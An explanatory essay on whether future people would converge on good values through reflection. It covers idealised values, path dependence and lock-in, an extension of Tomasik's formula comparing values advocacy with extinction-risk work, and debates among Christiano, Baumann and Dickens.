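# Would Future People Converge on Good Values? Moral Reflection and the Case for Shaping Values Now

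## What it means for values to converge under reflection

Moral convergence is the hypothesis that minds which start with different values would come to hold nearly the same ones, given enough information, argument, experience and time. Philosophers have long discussed it when asking whether moral claims can be true. Since the early 2010s, a smaller group of writers who want to improve the very long-run future has also treated it as a practical question, because they have to decide whether to work on what later generations will value or on making sure there are later generations.

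Suppose Ruth and Daniel both want to improve the far future. Ruth campaigns for the view that an animal's pain matters as much as the same pain in a human being, and she wants the view to spread before anyone makes decisions that will bind people for millennia. Daniel works on preventing pandemics that could end civilisation. He agrees with Ruth about animals, but he thinks that if she is right, people with another thousand years of science and philosophy behind them will see it, so he only needs to help ensure that those people exist. Ruth is less sure that they will see it.

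Nothing moral divides them. They disagree about a prediction: Daniel expects later people to converge on good values from wherever they start, and Ruth thinks the start may decide the end. (They might also disagree about how likely pandemics are, or about whether a campaign today leaves any trace in a thousand years, but suppose they don't.)

Both views have published counterparts. Brian Tomasik argued on his site Reducing Suffering in 2013 that spreading one's values often does more good, by one's own standards, than reducing the risk of human extinction. The first objection he considered and rejected was Daniel's, that people will discover the right things to value as intelligence and rationality progress. Paul Christiano (2013), in *Against moral advocacy*, doubted that changing society's long-term values would be particularly desirable even if it were possible. Tomasik has since added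 a partial concession to his essay, because Christiano persuaded him that compromise is more valuable than he had realised.

### Reflection and idealised values

Ruth has a hundred pounds for her partner's birthday and plans to buy him a watch. Then she hears that he has stopped wearing watches, so she looks for a book instead. This changes her plan but not her values, since she still wants to please him. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), written by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for the research group Forethought, describes a deeper change. After countless years of earnest thought, someone in Ruth's position might find that she can no longer justify giving her partner's interests more weight than a stranger's, and might want the money to go to strangers. Her values would then have changed, even though she had learnt nothing new about what the present would do for him.

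*Reflection* means revising one's values like this, with more information, argument, experience and time, and by steps one accepts. If a hypnotist made Ruth stop caring about her partner, that would not count as reflection.

Ruth's *idealised values* are the values she would hold after reflecting under specified good conditions. (Some authors say "extrapolated volition".) In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor describes the person at the end of this reflection as "perfectly wise and informed". That description leaves open what information Ruth gets, which arguments count, and how to resolve conflicts between her convictions. The rules that settle these questions make up the *idealising procedure*. One procedure might hold her loyalty to her partner fixed and let her reflect on everything else, while another lets her question the loyalty too. A procedure might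 also require her to trust a strong intuition (he's my partner) over a simple principle (everyone counts equally), or the reverse. Ruth could reach different idealised values through these procedures without making a mistake in any of them.

Gloor splits a reflection procedure into an environment, meaning the options a person has while she reflects, and a strategy, meaning how she uses them. His favourite environment is a comfortable retreat where she can consult a superintelligent and, as far as possible, neutral AI adviser, talk to simulated philosophers, and run experiments on copies of herself. Strategies range from conservative ones, which guard some convictions from the outset, to open-minded ones, which put off forming convictions while the person learns. A person may have no unique set of idealised values, Gloor adds. If small changes in the setup would lead Ruth to very different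 values, and she would hold each with confidence, then her values are *under-defined*, and convergence is in question even for her alone.

People's idealised values can agree even when their present values clash. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* gives the example of a Catholic and a hedonic utilitarian, someone who thinks that only pleasure and the absence of suffering matter in themselves. The best universe according to Catholicism looks nothing like the best one according to utilitarianism. The paper argues that the two people's idealised values might still not conflict, because Catholicism is false and would not survive reflection. A Catholic could also expect convergence, but would expect the utilitarian's values to change instead.

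### Moral truth and moral motivation

Whether minds that converge end up somewhere *good* depends on what makes values good. *Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. If torturing cats is wrong, a realist holds, it would still be wrong in a world where everybody approved of it, however long they had thought about it. *Subjectivism* is the view that what is good, for a given judge, depends on that judge's actual or idealised preferences. In the simplest version, one outcome is better than another just if you prefer it. More careful subjectivists appeal to what you would prefer after idealisation, so that you can be wrong about what is good even by your own standards. (Academic philosophers often file subjectivism under realism, as a "non-robust" kind, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note. They themselves set the two against each other, and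 that usage is the more convenient one for this topic.)

Philosophers also disagree about whether moral judgements necessarily motivate the people who make them. Both sides accept that these judgements typically move us to some degree, though we don't always act on them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* notes at the outset. *Motivação moral* (2022) defines internalism as the view that a moral judgement implies a motivation to act accordingly. On this view, someone who says stealing is wrong but feels no reluctance to steal doesn't really believe it. Externalists disagree, and think there could be an amoralist, a person who sincerely judges stealing to be wrong but has no motivation to avoid it.

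People can also want the good in different ways. *Convergence and Compromise* illustrates this with a man who asks to speak to the manager. If the manager is his friend, he wants to see that particular person and would lose interest if somebody else had the job. Philosophers say that he wants to see the manager *de re* ("of the thing"). If he has a complaint, he wants to see whoever the manager is, and may try to find out who that is. In this case, he wants to see the manager *de dicto* ("of what is said").

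Ruth wants less animal suffering and believes that this would be best. If she wouldn't change course after becoming convinced that something else was better, she is motivated by the good only *de re*, meaning that she wants the particular thing she believes is best, but not because it is best. If she would change course, she is motivated at least in part by wanting to do what is best, whatever it turns out to be. Some philosophers are suspicious of this second motive, which they see as a fetish for goodness in place of care for actual creatures. But Daniel is counting on later people to have it, since people who want only the particular things they already want have little reason to look for what is best.

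### How many minds, how close, how accurate, how moving

The claim that later people will converge can be modest or very strong, depending partly on whose minds it covers. *Broad convergence* means that minds of many kinds, including humans, AIs and aliens, would reach nearly the same values under good conditions. *Convergence among similar minds* means that only minds that start close together would do so. The similar minds might be all humans, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that they might equally be one nation, or the followers of one religion or moral outlook. They ask about most people *with power*, rather than most people overall, because the values of people with power will shape what happens.

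It is hard to judge how close two moral views are, because similar views can lead to very different futures. *Should we expect moral convergence?*, an unsigned and openly speculative draft, considers two utilitarians who agree on everything except whether digital minds count, and lists their views as extremely close within the whole space of possible moralities. With very advanced technology, however, the universes they would build would be nothing alike. A better measure of closeness is how much each of them would lose, by their own standards, if the other had their way. That loss may be large even between very similar views, if a really good future is as narrow a target as MacAskill and Moorhouse believe.

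Convergence is *accurate* if the minds converge on the correct values. If no values are correct independently of anyone's attitudes, as subjectivists hold, convergence is accurate if the minds converge on values that the person judging would endorse after reflection. Subjectivists can therefore call a convergence accurate only relative to a particular person. If everyone in the year 5000 holds values that Daniel would endorse after reflection and Ruth would not, Daniel is right to call the convergence accurate and Ruth is right to call it inaccurate.

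Convergence is *motivational* if people converge in what they are motivated to do as well as in what they believe is good. If externalism is true, everyone on a planet could agree that their treatment of animals is monstrous and continue to treat them the same way.

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask about all of this together, and call it "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence". *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary in their Forethought newsletter, describes this as future decision-makers avoiding all major moral mistakes, wanting to bring about good outcomes, and being able to. The future Daniel expects depends on something close to that. It also depends on circumstances, because the hypothesis concerns what would happen under reasonably good conditions. For MacAskill and Moorhouse, these conditions exclude "blockers" such as extinction, or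 an early decision that leaves later people unable to produce a very good future even if they try. If a blocker occurs, Daniel could be right about convergence and still not get the future he expects.

### Path dependence, drift and competition

Values might fail to converge in at least two ways, which the unsigned draft distinguishes. It considers what a wide variety of civilisations would value after a very long time, given that all of them have avoided extinction, unrecoverable collapse and AI dictatorship. Under *path dependence*, a civilisation's final values depend to a significant extent on its early conditions, so an observer could use those conditions to predict something about the final values. For example, a society that begins by taking animals seriously is more likely to end up doing so. Under *drift*, which the draft calls a random walk, knowing the early conditions doesn't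 help predict the final values. Because the distinction is based on prediction rather than causation, the draft also classes a process as a random walk if early values determine the final ones too chaotically for anyone to foresee the result.

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a small mathematical model in which reflection is only random drift. Each person's reflection is a random walk on a plane, and everyone starts from the same point. A person's expected distance from that point grows with the square root of time. The expected distance between any two people grows at the same rate but is √2 times larger, because both are moving. People who reflect four times as long therefore end up, on average, twice as far apart. If two people start from different points, the gap between their average final positions stays the same, but the scatter around those averages keeps growing and eventually becomes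 much larger than the gap.

Under path dependence, Ruth's campaign might still influence what people value ten thousand years from now. Under drift or convergence, its effect would eventually disappear, though she has no reason to mind if the convergence is accurate.

*Lock-in*, a state in which values or institutions become fixed for a very long time, is the strongest form of path dependence. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill prefers to treat path dependence as a matter of degree. He looks for effects that could easily not have occurred, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, and that predictably change how good we should expect the future to be. He adopts a definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, on which a feature of the world locks in when uncertainty about its long-run form falls sharply. A society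 can keep changing after that, but the range of long-run outcomes it might reach has narrowed.

People can also become alike without reflecting. Groups that grow faster crowd out slower ones, and if the same traits drive growth everywhere, the survivors will resemble one another. The draft's term for this is "power convergence": civilisations end up with values that serve economic power, technological power or population size, which have roughly nothing to do with what is good. Robin Hanson draws a related distinction in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, where he complains that MacAskill's earlier writing on lock-in confuses an immortal power that imposes its values on the world with decentralised competition that makes the "fittest" values the most common. Either would produce a great deal of agreement, but Daniel's hopes rest on agreement that people reach by thinking.

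### Convergence without realism, and realism without convergence

People who expect convergence are often moral realists, but either belief could be true without the other. Nearly all human beings like sweet things because they share an ancestry in which sugar was worth seeking, not because sugar is delicious independently of anyone's taste. Similarly, all reflecting minds might arrive at the same values because similar pressures had shaped them, even if subjectivism is true. The draft mentions another route to convergence, through the contractarian theories of Thomas Hobbes and David Gauthier. If morality consists of the terms on which self-interested agents would agree to live together, then agents with similar needs and powers may well settle on similar terms, even without independent moral facts to guide them.

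Moral realism could be true without values converging. The number of hairs on Julius Caesar's head on the morning of his death was either odd or even, and the answer doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, but no amount of inquiry will bring historians to agree on it. Moral truths might be just as inaccessible, or accessible only to some kinds of mind. And if externalism is true, everyone might find a moral truth and still want different things.

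Philosophers who define value by idealised desires disagree about whether those desires would converge. According to comments that the draft records, Michael Smith holds in *The Moral Problem* that claims about what we have reason to do can be true only if fully rational creatures would converge in what they desire, and he has some confidence that they would. David Lewis leaves open whether they would. David Sobel thinks convergence is unlikely but still accepts a form of subjectivism based on idealised desires.

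### Mostly-great futures, and linear and bounded values

The importance of convergence depends on how much value would be lost without it. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure a future's value as a fraction of the value of the best future that people could feasibly bring about, and a *mostly-great future* achieves most of that value. A future that scores low need not be bleak. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026) warns that even our own world, with all its harm and pain removed, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible, although a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one sounds barren.

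The score also depends on how a set of values responds to resources. *Linear values* count each further unit of resources as much as the last. Someone who thinks two thousand happy worlds are exactly twice as good as one thousand has linear values. So does someone who wants to own galaxies as collector's items, because values can be linear without being good. *Bounded values* can be almost fully satisfied with limited resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a person for whom things are about as good as they can get once family and friends live good lives and the future isn't abjectly bad.

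A hypothetical example shows how much the two differ. Suppose a group controls 100 of 10,000 available galaxies, or 1 per cent. If the group's values are linear, so that the value of *r* galaxies is proportional to *r*, it gets 1 per cent of the value it would get from all 10,000. If the value is instead *r*/(*r* + 1), which rises quickly and then levels off just below 1, the same 100 galaxies give a value of 100/101, which is about 99 per cent of what all 10,000 would give.

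People with bounded values can therefore get nearly everything they want even in a future where hardly anyone else shares their values, if they control a small part of it or can gain one through *moral trade*, an exchange that leaves the world better by each party's standards. A group with linear values that controls 1 per cent of the future, and finds nobody to trade with, gets only 1 per cent of what it wants. If Ruth's concern for animals is linear and Daniel's is bounded, Ruth stands to lose much more than Daniel if they expect convergence and it doesn't happen.

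## How the case for shaping values depends on the chance of convergence

Ruth and Daniel's choice of work depends on how likely later people are to converge, how likely it is that there will be later people, and how good the future would be if values didn't converge. It also depends on how much a campaigner or a pandemic researcher can change the last two. Tomasik's 2013 essay compares the two kinds of work with a short formula. The formula has no term for convergence, but one is easy to add, and even a small chance of convergence changes the result a lot.

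### Tomasik's formula

Tomasik imagines Bob, a utilitarian who wants to fill space with *utilitronium*, matter arranged to produce as much happiness as it can. Extinct people can't make utilitronium, so Bob concludes that he should work on preventing extinction. Tomasik replies that surviving people probably won't make it either, since most of them would find it pointless or even dystopian. (Tomasik doesn't share Bob's enthusiasm. He has mixed feelings about preventing extinction, because he fears that settling space could cause suffering on a vast scale.)

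Let *P* be the probability that humans settle space, *N* the number of people competing to decide what the future looks like, and *U* the number of them who want utilitronium. Bob values a universe rich in utilitronium at 1 and an empty universe at 0. He values anything else people might build at roughly 0 too, because it would produce so much less happiness. If each of the *N* people is equally likely to get their way, or if they split the resources of space equally, the expected value of the future for Bob is *P* × *U*/*N*.

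Now suppose that Bob can raise either *P* by *X* per cent or *U* by *Y* per cent, relative to their present sizes. Working on survival gains him *X* × *P* × *U*/*N*, and working on values gains *Y* × *P* × *U*/*N*. These differ only in *X* and *Y*, so Bob should work on whichever number he can raise by the larger percentage. Tomasik guesses that a multi-million-dollar organisation would be lucky to achieve an *X* of 0.1 per cent, because nearly everyone already wants to avoid extinction, governments will spend billions on avoiding it, and much of the risk is beyond anyone's control. A similar organisation promoting utilitronium could plausibly achieve a *Y* of 1, 5 or 10 per cent. If the view has only 5,000 supporters, winning over 50 more people is enough for a *Y* of 1 per cent.

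(Tomasik describes *X* as a cut in extinction risk, but his formula treats it as a proportional rise in *P*. If *P* is 0.8 and extinction is the only obstacle to settling space, cutting the risk by 0.1 per cent raises *P* by only a quarter of what the formula allows. The slip favours survival work, so correcting it would help his case.)

The advantage of values work shrinks as a view gains supporters. If 50 million out of 500 million deciders already wanted utilitronium, 50,000 new supporters would increase their number by only 0.1 per cent. In *On values spreading*, Michael Dickens (2015) used this point against campaigns like Ruth's, arguing that so many people already care about animals that it is relatively hard to increase the proportion who do.

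Tomasik then corrects for the possibility that other futures are worth something to Bob after all. Call their value *E*, which he thinks is probably below 0.001. Survival work protects those futures too, so it now gains about *X* × *P* × (*U*/*N* + *E*), while the gain from values work hardly changes. Dividing the gain from survival work by the gain from values work gives

(*X*/*Y*) × [1 + *E*/(*U*/*N*)].

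If *U*/*N* is 0.00001 and *E* is 0.0001, this comes to 11*X*/*Y*, so values work is better only if *Y* is more than eleven times *X*. Tomasik can easily imagine *Y* being a thousand times *X* when there are 5,000 supporters among 500 million deciders. Values work would then be about 90 times as good.

### Adding a chance of convergence

In a footnote, Tomasik says that *U*/*N* is really the share of supporters in the far future, although his guesses about *Y* concern supporters whom an organisation could win fairly soon. He thinks some of the increase would last. Daniel would say it doesn't matter whether it lasts, because later people will find good values anyway. Tomasik replies that organisms have to become more intelligent to survive, since they all live in the same real world and must learn how it works, but he sees no similar pressure to share his values. Tastes in fashion, art, theology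 and ethics have come and gone.

He may well be right. But his formula in effect sets Daniel's chance of being right at zero, and a small chance would change the comparison a lot.

The extension that follows is only an illustration, and neither its formula nor its numbers come from Tomasik or his critics. Let *c* be the chance that reflection leads people to good values wherever they start, and that they act on those values. Let *s* be the share of the best feasible value that the future achieves otherwise. If convergence brings the full value of 1, the expected value of the future is

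*P* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *s*].

Suppose that *P* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.01. Daniel's project would raise *P* by 0.001, and Ruth's would raise *s* by 0.0001. Ruth's increase is smaller in absolute terms but larger in relative terms. Her project raises *s* by 1 per cent of its starting value, while Daniel's raises *P* by 0.125 per cent, which is close to what Tomasik guessed for Bob. The table gives the expected gain from each project, in millionths of the value of the best feasible future.

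| Chance of convergence (*c*) | Gain from Daniel's survival work | Gain from Ruth's values work | Which is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 80 | Values work, 8 to 1 |
| 0.065 | 74 | 75 | About even |
| 0.1 | 109 | 72 | Survival work, 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 505 | 40 | Survival work, 13 to 1 |

In this example, the chance of convergence weakens Ruth's case more by raising the value of survival than by reducing the effect of her campaign. At *c* = 0.1, her campaign keeps nine-tenths of its effect, but it still does less good than Daniel's work. A surviving civilisation is worth 0.01 on average if there is no chance of convergence and 0.505 if the chance is one half, so saving it does about fifty times as much good in the second case. Even if Ruth reasonably thinks that values probably won't converge and that her campaign would probably have a lasting effect, she can still do more good by joining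 Daniel.

### What the answer depends on

Let *X* and *Y* again stand for the proportional gains, this time in *P* and *s*. The two projects are equally good when

*c*/(1 − *c*) = *s* × (*Y*/*X* − 1).

The left-hand side is the odds of convergence. In the example, *s* is 0.01 and *Y* is eight times *X*, so the break-even odds are 0.07, a probability of about 0.065. These odds are low because *s* is low. When the outlook without convergence is poor, it is easy to raise *s* by a large percentage, but even a large percentage increase adds very little value compared with a future in which people converge.

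In Tomasik's example, where *U*/*N* is 0.00001 and *Y* is a thousand times *X*, values work was about 90 times as good as survival work. Adding a chance of convergence of about 1 per cent makes them equal. Rare values may take little work to spread, but when they are this rare, a very small chance that everyone will come to hold them anyway is enough to cancel that advantage.

The break-even point also depends heavily on the other inputs. It would rise from 0.065 to 0.44 if Ruth could raise *s* by 0.001 instead of 0.0001, or if Daniel could raise *P* by only 0.0001. If *P* were 0.4, with everything else unchanged, the break-even point would fall to about 0.03, because Ruth's work only matters if civilisation survives. And if the future without convergence were ten times as good (*s* = 0.1) but Ruth could still raise *s* by only 0.0001, Daniel's project would be better even at *c* = 0.

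Nobody has measured any of these quantities. Dickens found no obvious flaw in Tomasik's mathematics, but he gave the argument little weight because its inputs come from the reader's intuitions rather than from evidence about how easy values are to change. This complaint applies more strongly to the version with *c*, which needs one more guess than Tomasik's did. That version is mainly useful for showing which guesses matter.

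How optimistic someone is about the future overall doesn't settle the matter either. Forethought's case for improving the quality of the future starts from a chance of survival above 80 per cent and an expected value, if we survive, below 10 per cent of the best feasible. That leaves more room to improve quality than survival, though the author thinks quality is probably harder to change. In the illustration, with *s* at 0.01, an expected value below 10 per cent is consistent with any *c* up to about 0.09. The break-even point of 0.065 falls within that range, so two people who both expect less than 10 per cent could still choose different projects.

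The extended formula also assumes that whatever Ruth adds to *s* lasts, which favours her. Her influence might fade over the centuries even if values never converge. Tomasik thinks it very likely that entropy or Darwinian competition will wipe out our values, but he sees some chance that in the next few centuries a single dominant power will arise and preserve its goals indefinitely, or that separate regions of space will each preserve their own. Christiano was more doubtful. He thought that convincing another 10 per cent of the world to share his values would raise the value of the future by less than 1 per cent through its effect on far-future values. He has also argued that patient people tend to gain influence over time, whatever anyone preaches today. A tenfold discount of this kind would cut Ruth's gain at *c* = 0 from 80 millionths to 8, so Daniel's gain of 10 millionths would be larger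 even without convergence.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* considers both convergence and fading as reasons to put survival first. It argues against the view that nearly all futures are either close to the best or close to worthless, so that we should care only about avoiding the worthless ones. That view would be roughly right if society were very likely to converge on a near-best form. The authors don't think the arguments for such convergence are strong, and they point out that different groups may divide the future's resources, which could leave its value somewhere in the middle. On fading, they reply that values and institutions might lock in this century. If they are right, Ruth has both things she needs, a low *c* and influence that could last.

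Convergence erases harmful changes in values as well as good ones. Suppose a rival campaign persuades people that animals don't matter at all, and lowers *s* by 0.0001. The expected loss is 80 millionths at *c* = 0 and 40 at *c* = 0.5, exactly what Ruth would have gained by raising it. So Daniel can't consistently dismiss Ruth's campaign because people will find the truth anyway and also lie awake over her opponents. He does have reason to worry about opponents who would stop people from reflecting, by punishing dissent for example, since they would lower *c* itself. (He should also worry more if unconverged futures can be worse than extinction, because then *s* may be negative.)

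### The zero-sum objection

The gains described so far are gains by one person's standards. But Tomasik points out that anyone with unusual aims can use his argument. His examples include people who want more proofs in number theory, and Christians who could simulate vast numbers of tiny minds that accept Jesus as their saviour. If they all take his advice, they will spend their time competing over what the future contains instead of working to prevent extinction.

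Tomasik anticipated this and replied that if every effective altruist (someone who uses evidence to try to do as much good as possible) stopped working to prevent extinction, the total risk would barely change, because most of it depends on forces they can't control. Even if nine friends with other aims followed Bob's example, the loss to extinction prevention would be only ten times his own contribution, and values work might be 10 or 100 times as effective.

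Christiano's reply is about how to treat people with other aims. He argues that everyone can use their resources either to make the pie bigger or to get a bigger share of it, and that everyone would much prefer a world in which people made it bigger.

Suppose Ruth's rival is Marcus, who loves wild nature and doesn't mind that animals suffer in it. Each can spend a year either campaigning or working on pandemics. Campaigning moves 3 units of value from the other person's side to one's own, and pandemic work gives both of them 2 units. If both campaign, they end the year where they began. If both work on pandemics, each gains 4. If only Ruth campaigns, she gains 5 and Marcus loses 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by 1 unit by campaigning, whatever the other does, yet both would be much better off if neither campaigned.

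Christiano thinks people should often cooperate in such cases even without a realistic hope that the other side will do the same. He asks what you would do if the other player were a perfect copy of you, made a few seconds ago. The copy will presumably choose as you do, so defecting seems foolish. He then asks how many seconds would have to pass before you would defect. He believes the reasoning also applies to groups of people, perhaps even more strongly.

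That extension is difficult because Marcus is not a copy of Ruth, and her staying at home may be very weak evidence of what he will do. Tomasik's essay argued that our choices are probably too weakly correlated with other people's for restraint by one side to produce restraint by all, so it would be better to build institutions that reward cooperation. Christiano gives another reason for restraint, which doesn't depend on an unusual decision theory. Altruists need the rest of the world to broadly support what they do, and it is easier to find allies for a project that most people think is good than for an attempt to steer the future away from what most people want. He thinks this effect is large, and it is probably his most persuasive argument for someone in Ruth's position.

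Christiano also gives some weight to other people's preferences for their own sake, even when their values would differ from his after reflection. A future without convergence is then less of a loss to him, because Marcus's descendants would be getting what they want after careful thought. In the formula, *s* is higher for him than for someone who cares only about her own side's aims.

The zero-sum objection is strongest when convergence is unlikely, which is also when values work looked best. If Ruth and Marcus would agree after enough reflection, the main loss from campaigning against each other is the wasted year. If they would never agree, the conflict is real, *c* is low, and by the formula each should campaign. The 8 to 1 advantage at *c* = 0 may be correct for Ruth by her standards and for Marcus by his, even though both would do better if they agreed not to act on it.

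### Arguing for values and merely promoting them

Tomasik later came to disagree with his essay, but only insofar as it encourages defection in prisoner's dilemmas among many parties. He no longer supports campaigning that only promotes one's own values, which he says wastes resources that could go to projects that benefit everyone. He doesn't object to offering people arguments and thought experiments that help them discover what they really care about, and he thinks people should welcome this.

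In the illustration, helping people to reflect raises *c* and not *s*. Raising *c* by 0.0001 adds about 79 millionths to the value of the future, whatever the current value of *c*. Raising *s* by the same amount adds 80 millionths when *c* = 0 and 40 millionths when *c* = 0.5. If both were equally easy, helping people to reflect would be about as good as promoting values when there is no chance of convergence, and about twice as good when the chance is one half. No one knows whether they are equally easy.

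Tobias Baumann (2017), in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, similarly distinguishes the part of advocacy's effect that gives people arguments and moves them towards what they would endorse on reflection from the part that just promotes the advocate's values. He says only the second part is a problem for cooperation. He also doubts that most advocacy harms anyone, because few people lose much if an egoist becomes an altruist or if concern for animals spreads. Altruistic values are hardly ever exact opposites, since nobody wants to minimise total welfare.

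Baumann concludes from this that even pure promotion is positive-sum unless the values are completely opposed, which seems too strong. Suppose each galaxy is worth 1 to the side that controls it and 0.3 to the other side, because their aims overlap. When Ruth's side wins a galaxy from Marcus's, it gains 0.7 and his loses 0.7. The overlap makes the stakes smaller, but the sum is still zero. Baumann's conclusion holds up better when the converts previously cared about neither side's aims. If an egoist's galaxy was worth 0.1 to each side and the egoist joins Ruth, her side gains 0.9 and Marcus's gains 0.2.

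Baumann adds that Ruth could rationally defect even if she is in a prisoner's dilemma, though he thinks cooperation is plausibly the better strategy because the same parties interact repeatedly. He notes that political groups already have a rough method for handling such conflicts, in which each group pushes its own priorities and they then compromise, for instance in parliament. This falls short of the theoretical ideal but works to some extent. It requires that the losers still have something to bargain with when the campaigning stops, which a lock-in might prevent.

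Baumann is also less worried than Christiano that advocacy will leave no trace. Critics argue that values return to equilibrium after a disturbance, as an ecosystem does, partly because campaigns provoke resistance. The Westboro Baptist Church, known for its hatred of gay people, may have created more activists for gay rights than against them. Baumann answers that disagreeing with an idea is different from fighting for its opposite. He wrote in 2017 that there was no movement against effective altruism or against concern for animals, though effective altruism has since gained some determined opponents. He accepts that values evolve chaotically, but this doesn't mean that a campaign's effect must shrink, and it could grow if converts convert others.

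Baumann's better answer is that advocacy can produce altruists who do something useful in the next few decades, such as helping to shape advanced AI. This would matter even if the distribution of values later returned to where it was. If Ruth's converts went to work with Daniel, for example, her campaign would raise *P*, and convergence would make the campaign more valuable instead of less. Baumann is still fairly agnostic about whether advocacy does more good than direct work on new technologies.

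Dickens came to agree with Daniel about a month after believing the opposite. In 2014 and 2015, when he generally accepted the case for spreading values, he had given his whole donations budget to animal charities. He was troubled partly by the risk of overconfidence. He estimated that he had thought about his values more carefully than perhaps 99.9 per cent of people, but that leaves some 7 million who had thought just as carefully, and many of them disagree with him. He concluded that people should play zero-sum games over values only when they are very confident of being right. Like Tomasik, he made an exception for well-constructed arguments, which do good even when the person making them is wrong, provided that the audience can judge them well.

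He also saw survival as a hedge. People who disagree about values can mostly agree on preventing extinction, and a civilisation that lasts longer has more time to find the correct values. This gives people with different aims a good reason to work together. But extra time helps only if people would use it to reach better values, so how much the hedge is worth also depends on *c*.

One commenter on the post observed that the case for shaping values also depends on what a person wants from reflection. If Dickens wants whatever smart, rational people would settle on after long thought, he has little reason to promote his present views. He has much more reason to promote them if he cares about the values his genes and upbringing happened to give him. For a subjectivist, then, *c* can differ from person to person.

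Another commenter argued that there is no hurry if values spread through rational discussion, because a secure civilisation will have plenty of time to talk. If they spread in any other way, it isn't clear in what sense they are correct, and the commenter would consider the attempt to spread them evil and fight it. Ruth can accept most of this and still think that shaping values is urgent if she expects somebody to end the discussion early. Dickens had thought extinction considerably more likely than a lock-in of bad values. A commenter replied that even if humans keep control of advanced AI, it will most probably favour particular values or give particular groups most of the power. Dickens answered that he hadn't considered this especially likely, and that missing it after many hours of thought made him less sure of his ability to reason about the far future at all.

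## Arguments that reflection would bring different minds to the same values

In the worked example, Daniel's project overtakes Ruth's once the chance of convergence exceeds about 6.5 per cent. He can therefore rely on arguments that fall well short of proof, as long as Ruth can't dismiss them entirely. The safest argument is only that people will make fewer mistakes. More ambitious arguments are based on moral truth or the nature of rationality, and would apply to aliens and machines as well as humans.

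### Mistakes that better advisers could remove

In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that some moral disputes are really disputes about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. In other disputes, someone reasons badly from a principle that both sides accept. A man might condemn eating dogs because dogs suffer, and agree that pigs suffer just as much, but eat pork without noticing the inconsistency. Errors of this kind are "transparent", meaning that people recognise them once someone points them out.

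This suggests an argument that takes no stand on moral truth. Much moral disagreement comes from factual mistakes and transparent errors. Very capable AI advisers could remove most of both. So among people who had such advisers and listened to them, much moral disagreement would disappear. (Whether people would listen is a separate question.)

The premise about AI looks strong. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can only just do philosophy at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it very likely that AI will eventually reason about ethics better than any human. They expect each person to be able to run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years.

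The premise about the sources of disagreement is weaker, because people often use factual claims to defend views they hold for other reasons. If an opponent of euthanasia learns that the safeguards work but still objects that life is sacred, the objection never depended on whether the safeguards worked. One can reply that some people do change their minds when they learn the facts, and that the others at least learn what they disagree about.

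But even if both premises are true, the argument shows only that *much* disagreement would disappear, and a single remaining difference can still lead to very different futures. MacAskill and Moorhouse think reflection might well lead people in very different directions even if nobody makes an empirical or conceptual mistake.

New knowledge can also unsettle values that seemed clear. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes a spectrum of possible results when people restate their values in terms of a better understanding of the world. At one end, very similar values become very different because the result depends heavily on the details of the restatement. At the other, values that started far apart turn out to refer to different aspects of the same thing.

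Reflection could reveal hidden disagreement or hidden agreement. Two people who value the survival of persons might agree in every case they have met, but once it becomes possible to copy minds, one finds that she cares about memories while the other cares about the living body. A society that prizes honour and one that prizes harmony might discover that both had been protecting trust between neighbours. Nobody knows which kind of case is more common, so AI advisers could well help people find their basic values sooner without bringing those values any closer together.

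### Stronger reasons for the truth

Two civilisations that have never met can both prove that there is no largest prime number. They need have little else in common, because the proof is good and anyone who can follow it will see that it is. Moral realists can hope for something similar in ethics:

1. Some moral view is correct, and the reasons for it are stronger than the reasons for any rival.
2. Given enough time, information and ability, good reasoners accept the view with the strongest reasons, wherever they started.
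3. So good reasoners of every kind would come to accept the correct moral view.

The philosopher Michael Huemer holds such a view. According to *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (Hassan, 2019), he thinks people can know some things a priori, by reasoning rather than observation, and can form reliable moral beliefs in the same way as mathematical ones if they overcome their biases.

A subjectivist will reject the first premise, but the argument should still affect what she does unless she is very sure of her subjectivism. Suppose Ruth thinks moral realism is 20 per cent likely to be true and that, if it is, later people have an even chance of finding the correct view and acting on it. This alone gives a 10 per cent chance of convergence, which is enough to make Daniel's project better in the example. To stay below the break-even point, Ruth would have to think realism less than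 about 13 per cent likely, or be more pessimistic about people finding the truth and acting on it.

There are good reasons for that pessimism. Mathematicians who disagree about a theorem agree that a proof would settle the matter. Hassan, developing a point by the philosopher J. L. Mackie, argues that scientists disagree because their evidence is inadequate, but usually agree about which experiments would help. In ethics, people use thought experiments, analogies and appeals to empathy, but they don't agree on how much any of these should count.

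Perhaps people still disagree about ethics because the subject is young. In a passage quoted in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel 1999), Derek Parfit observed that a majority of people have openly disbelieved in God only very recently, so ethics without religion is at an early stage. He concluded that we can't yet predict whether we will all agree, as we do in mathematics. This is a reason not to rule out agreement, but only a weak reason to expect it.

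The comparison with mathematics can also work against the realist. Mathematicians accept both Euclid's geometry and geometries in which his rule about parallel lines fails, because each follows from its own axioms. If basic moral convictions are like axioms, perfect reasoners could agree about what follows from Ruth's convictions and what follows from Marcus's, and neither Ruth nor Marcus would have a reason to switch. A realist has to reply that some moral axioms are evident to anyone who understands them.

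Bernard Williams allowed that human beings might well converge in ethics, but he doubted that moral facts would explain it, whereas scientists might converge because of how things actually are. This needn't concern a subjectivist who likes where people end up, but it should concern a realist, because if moral facts don't explain why people agree, their shared view could be right only by luck.

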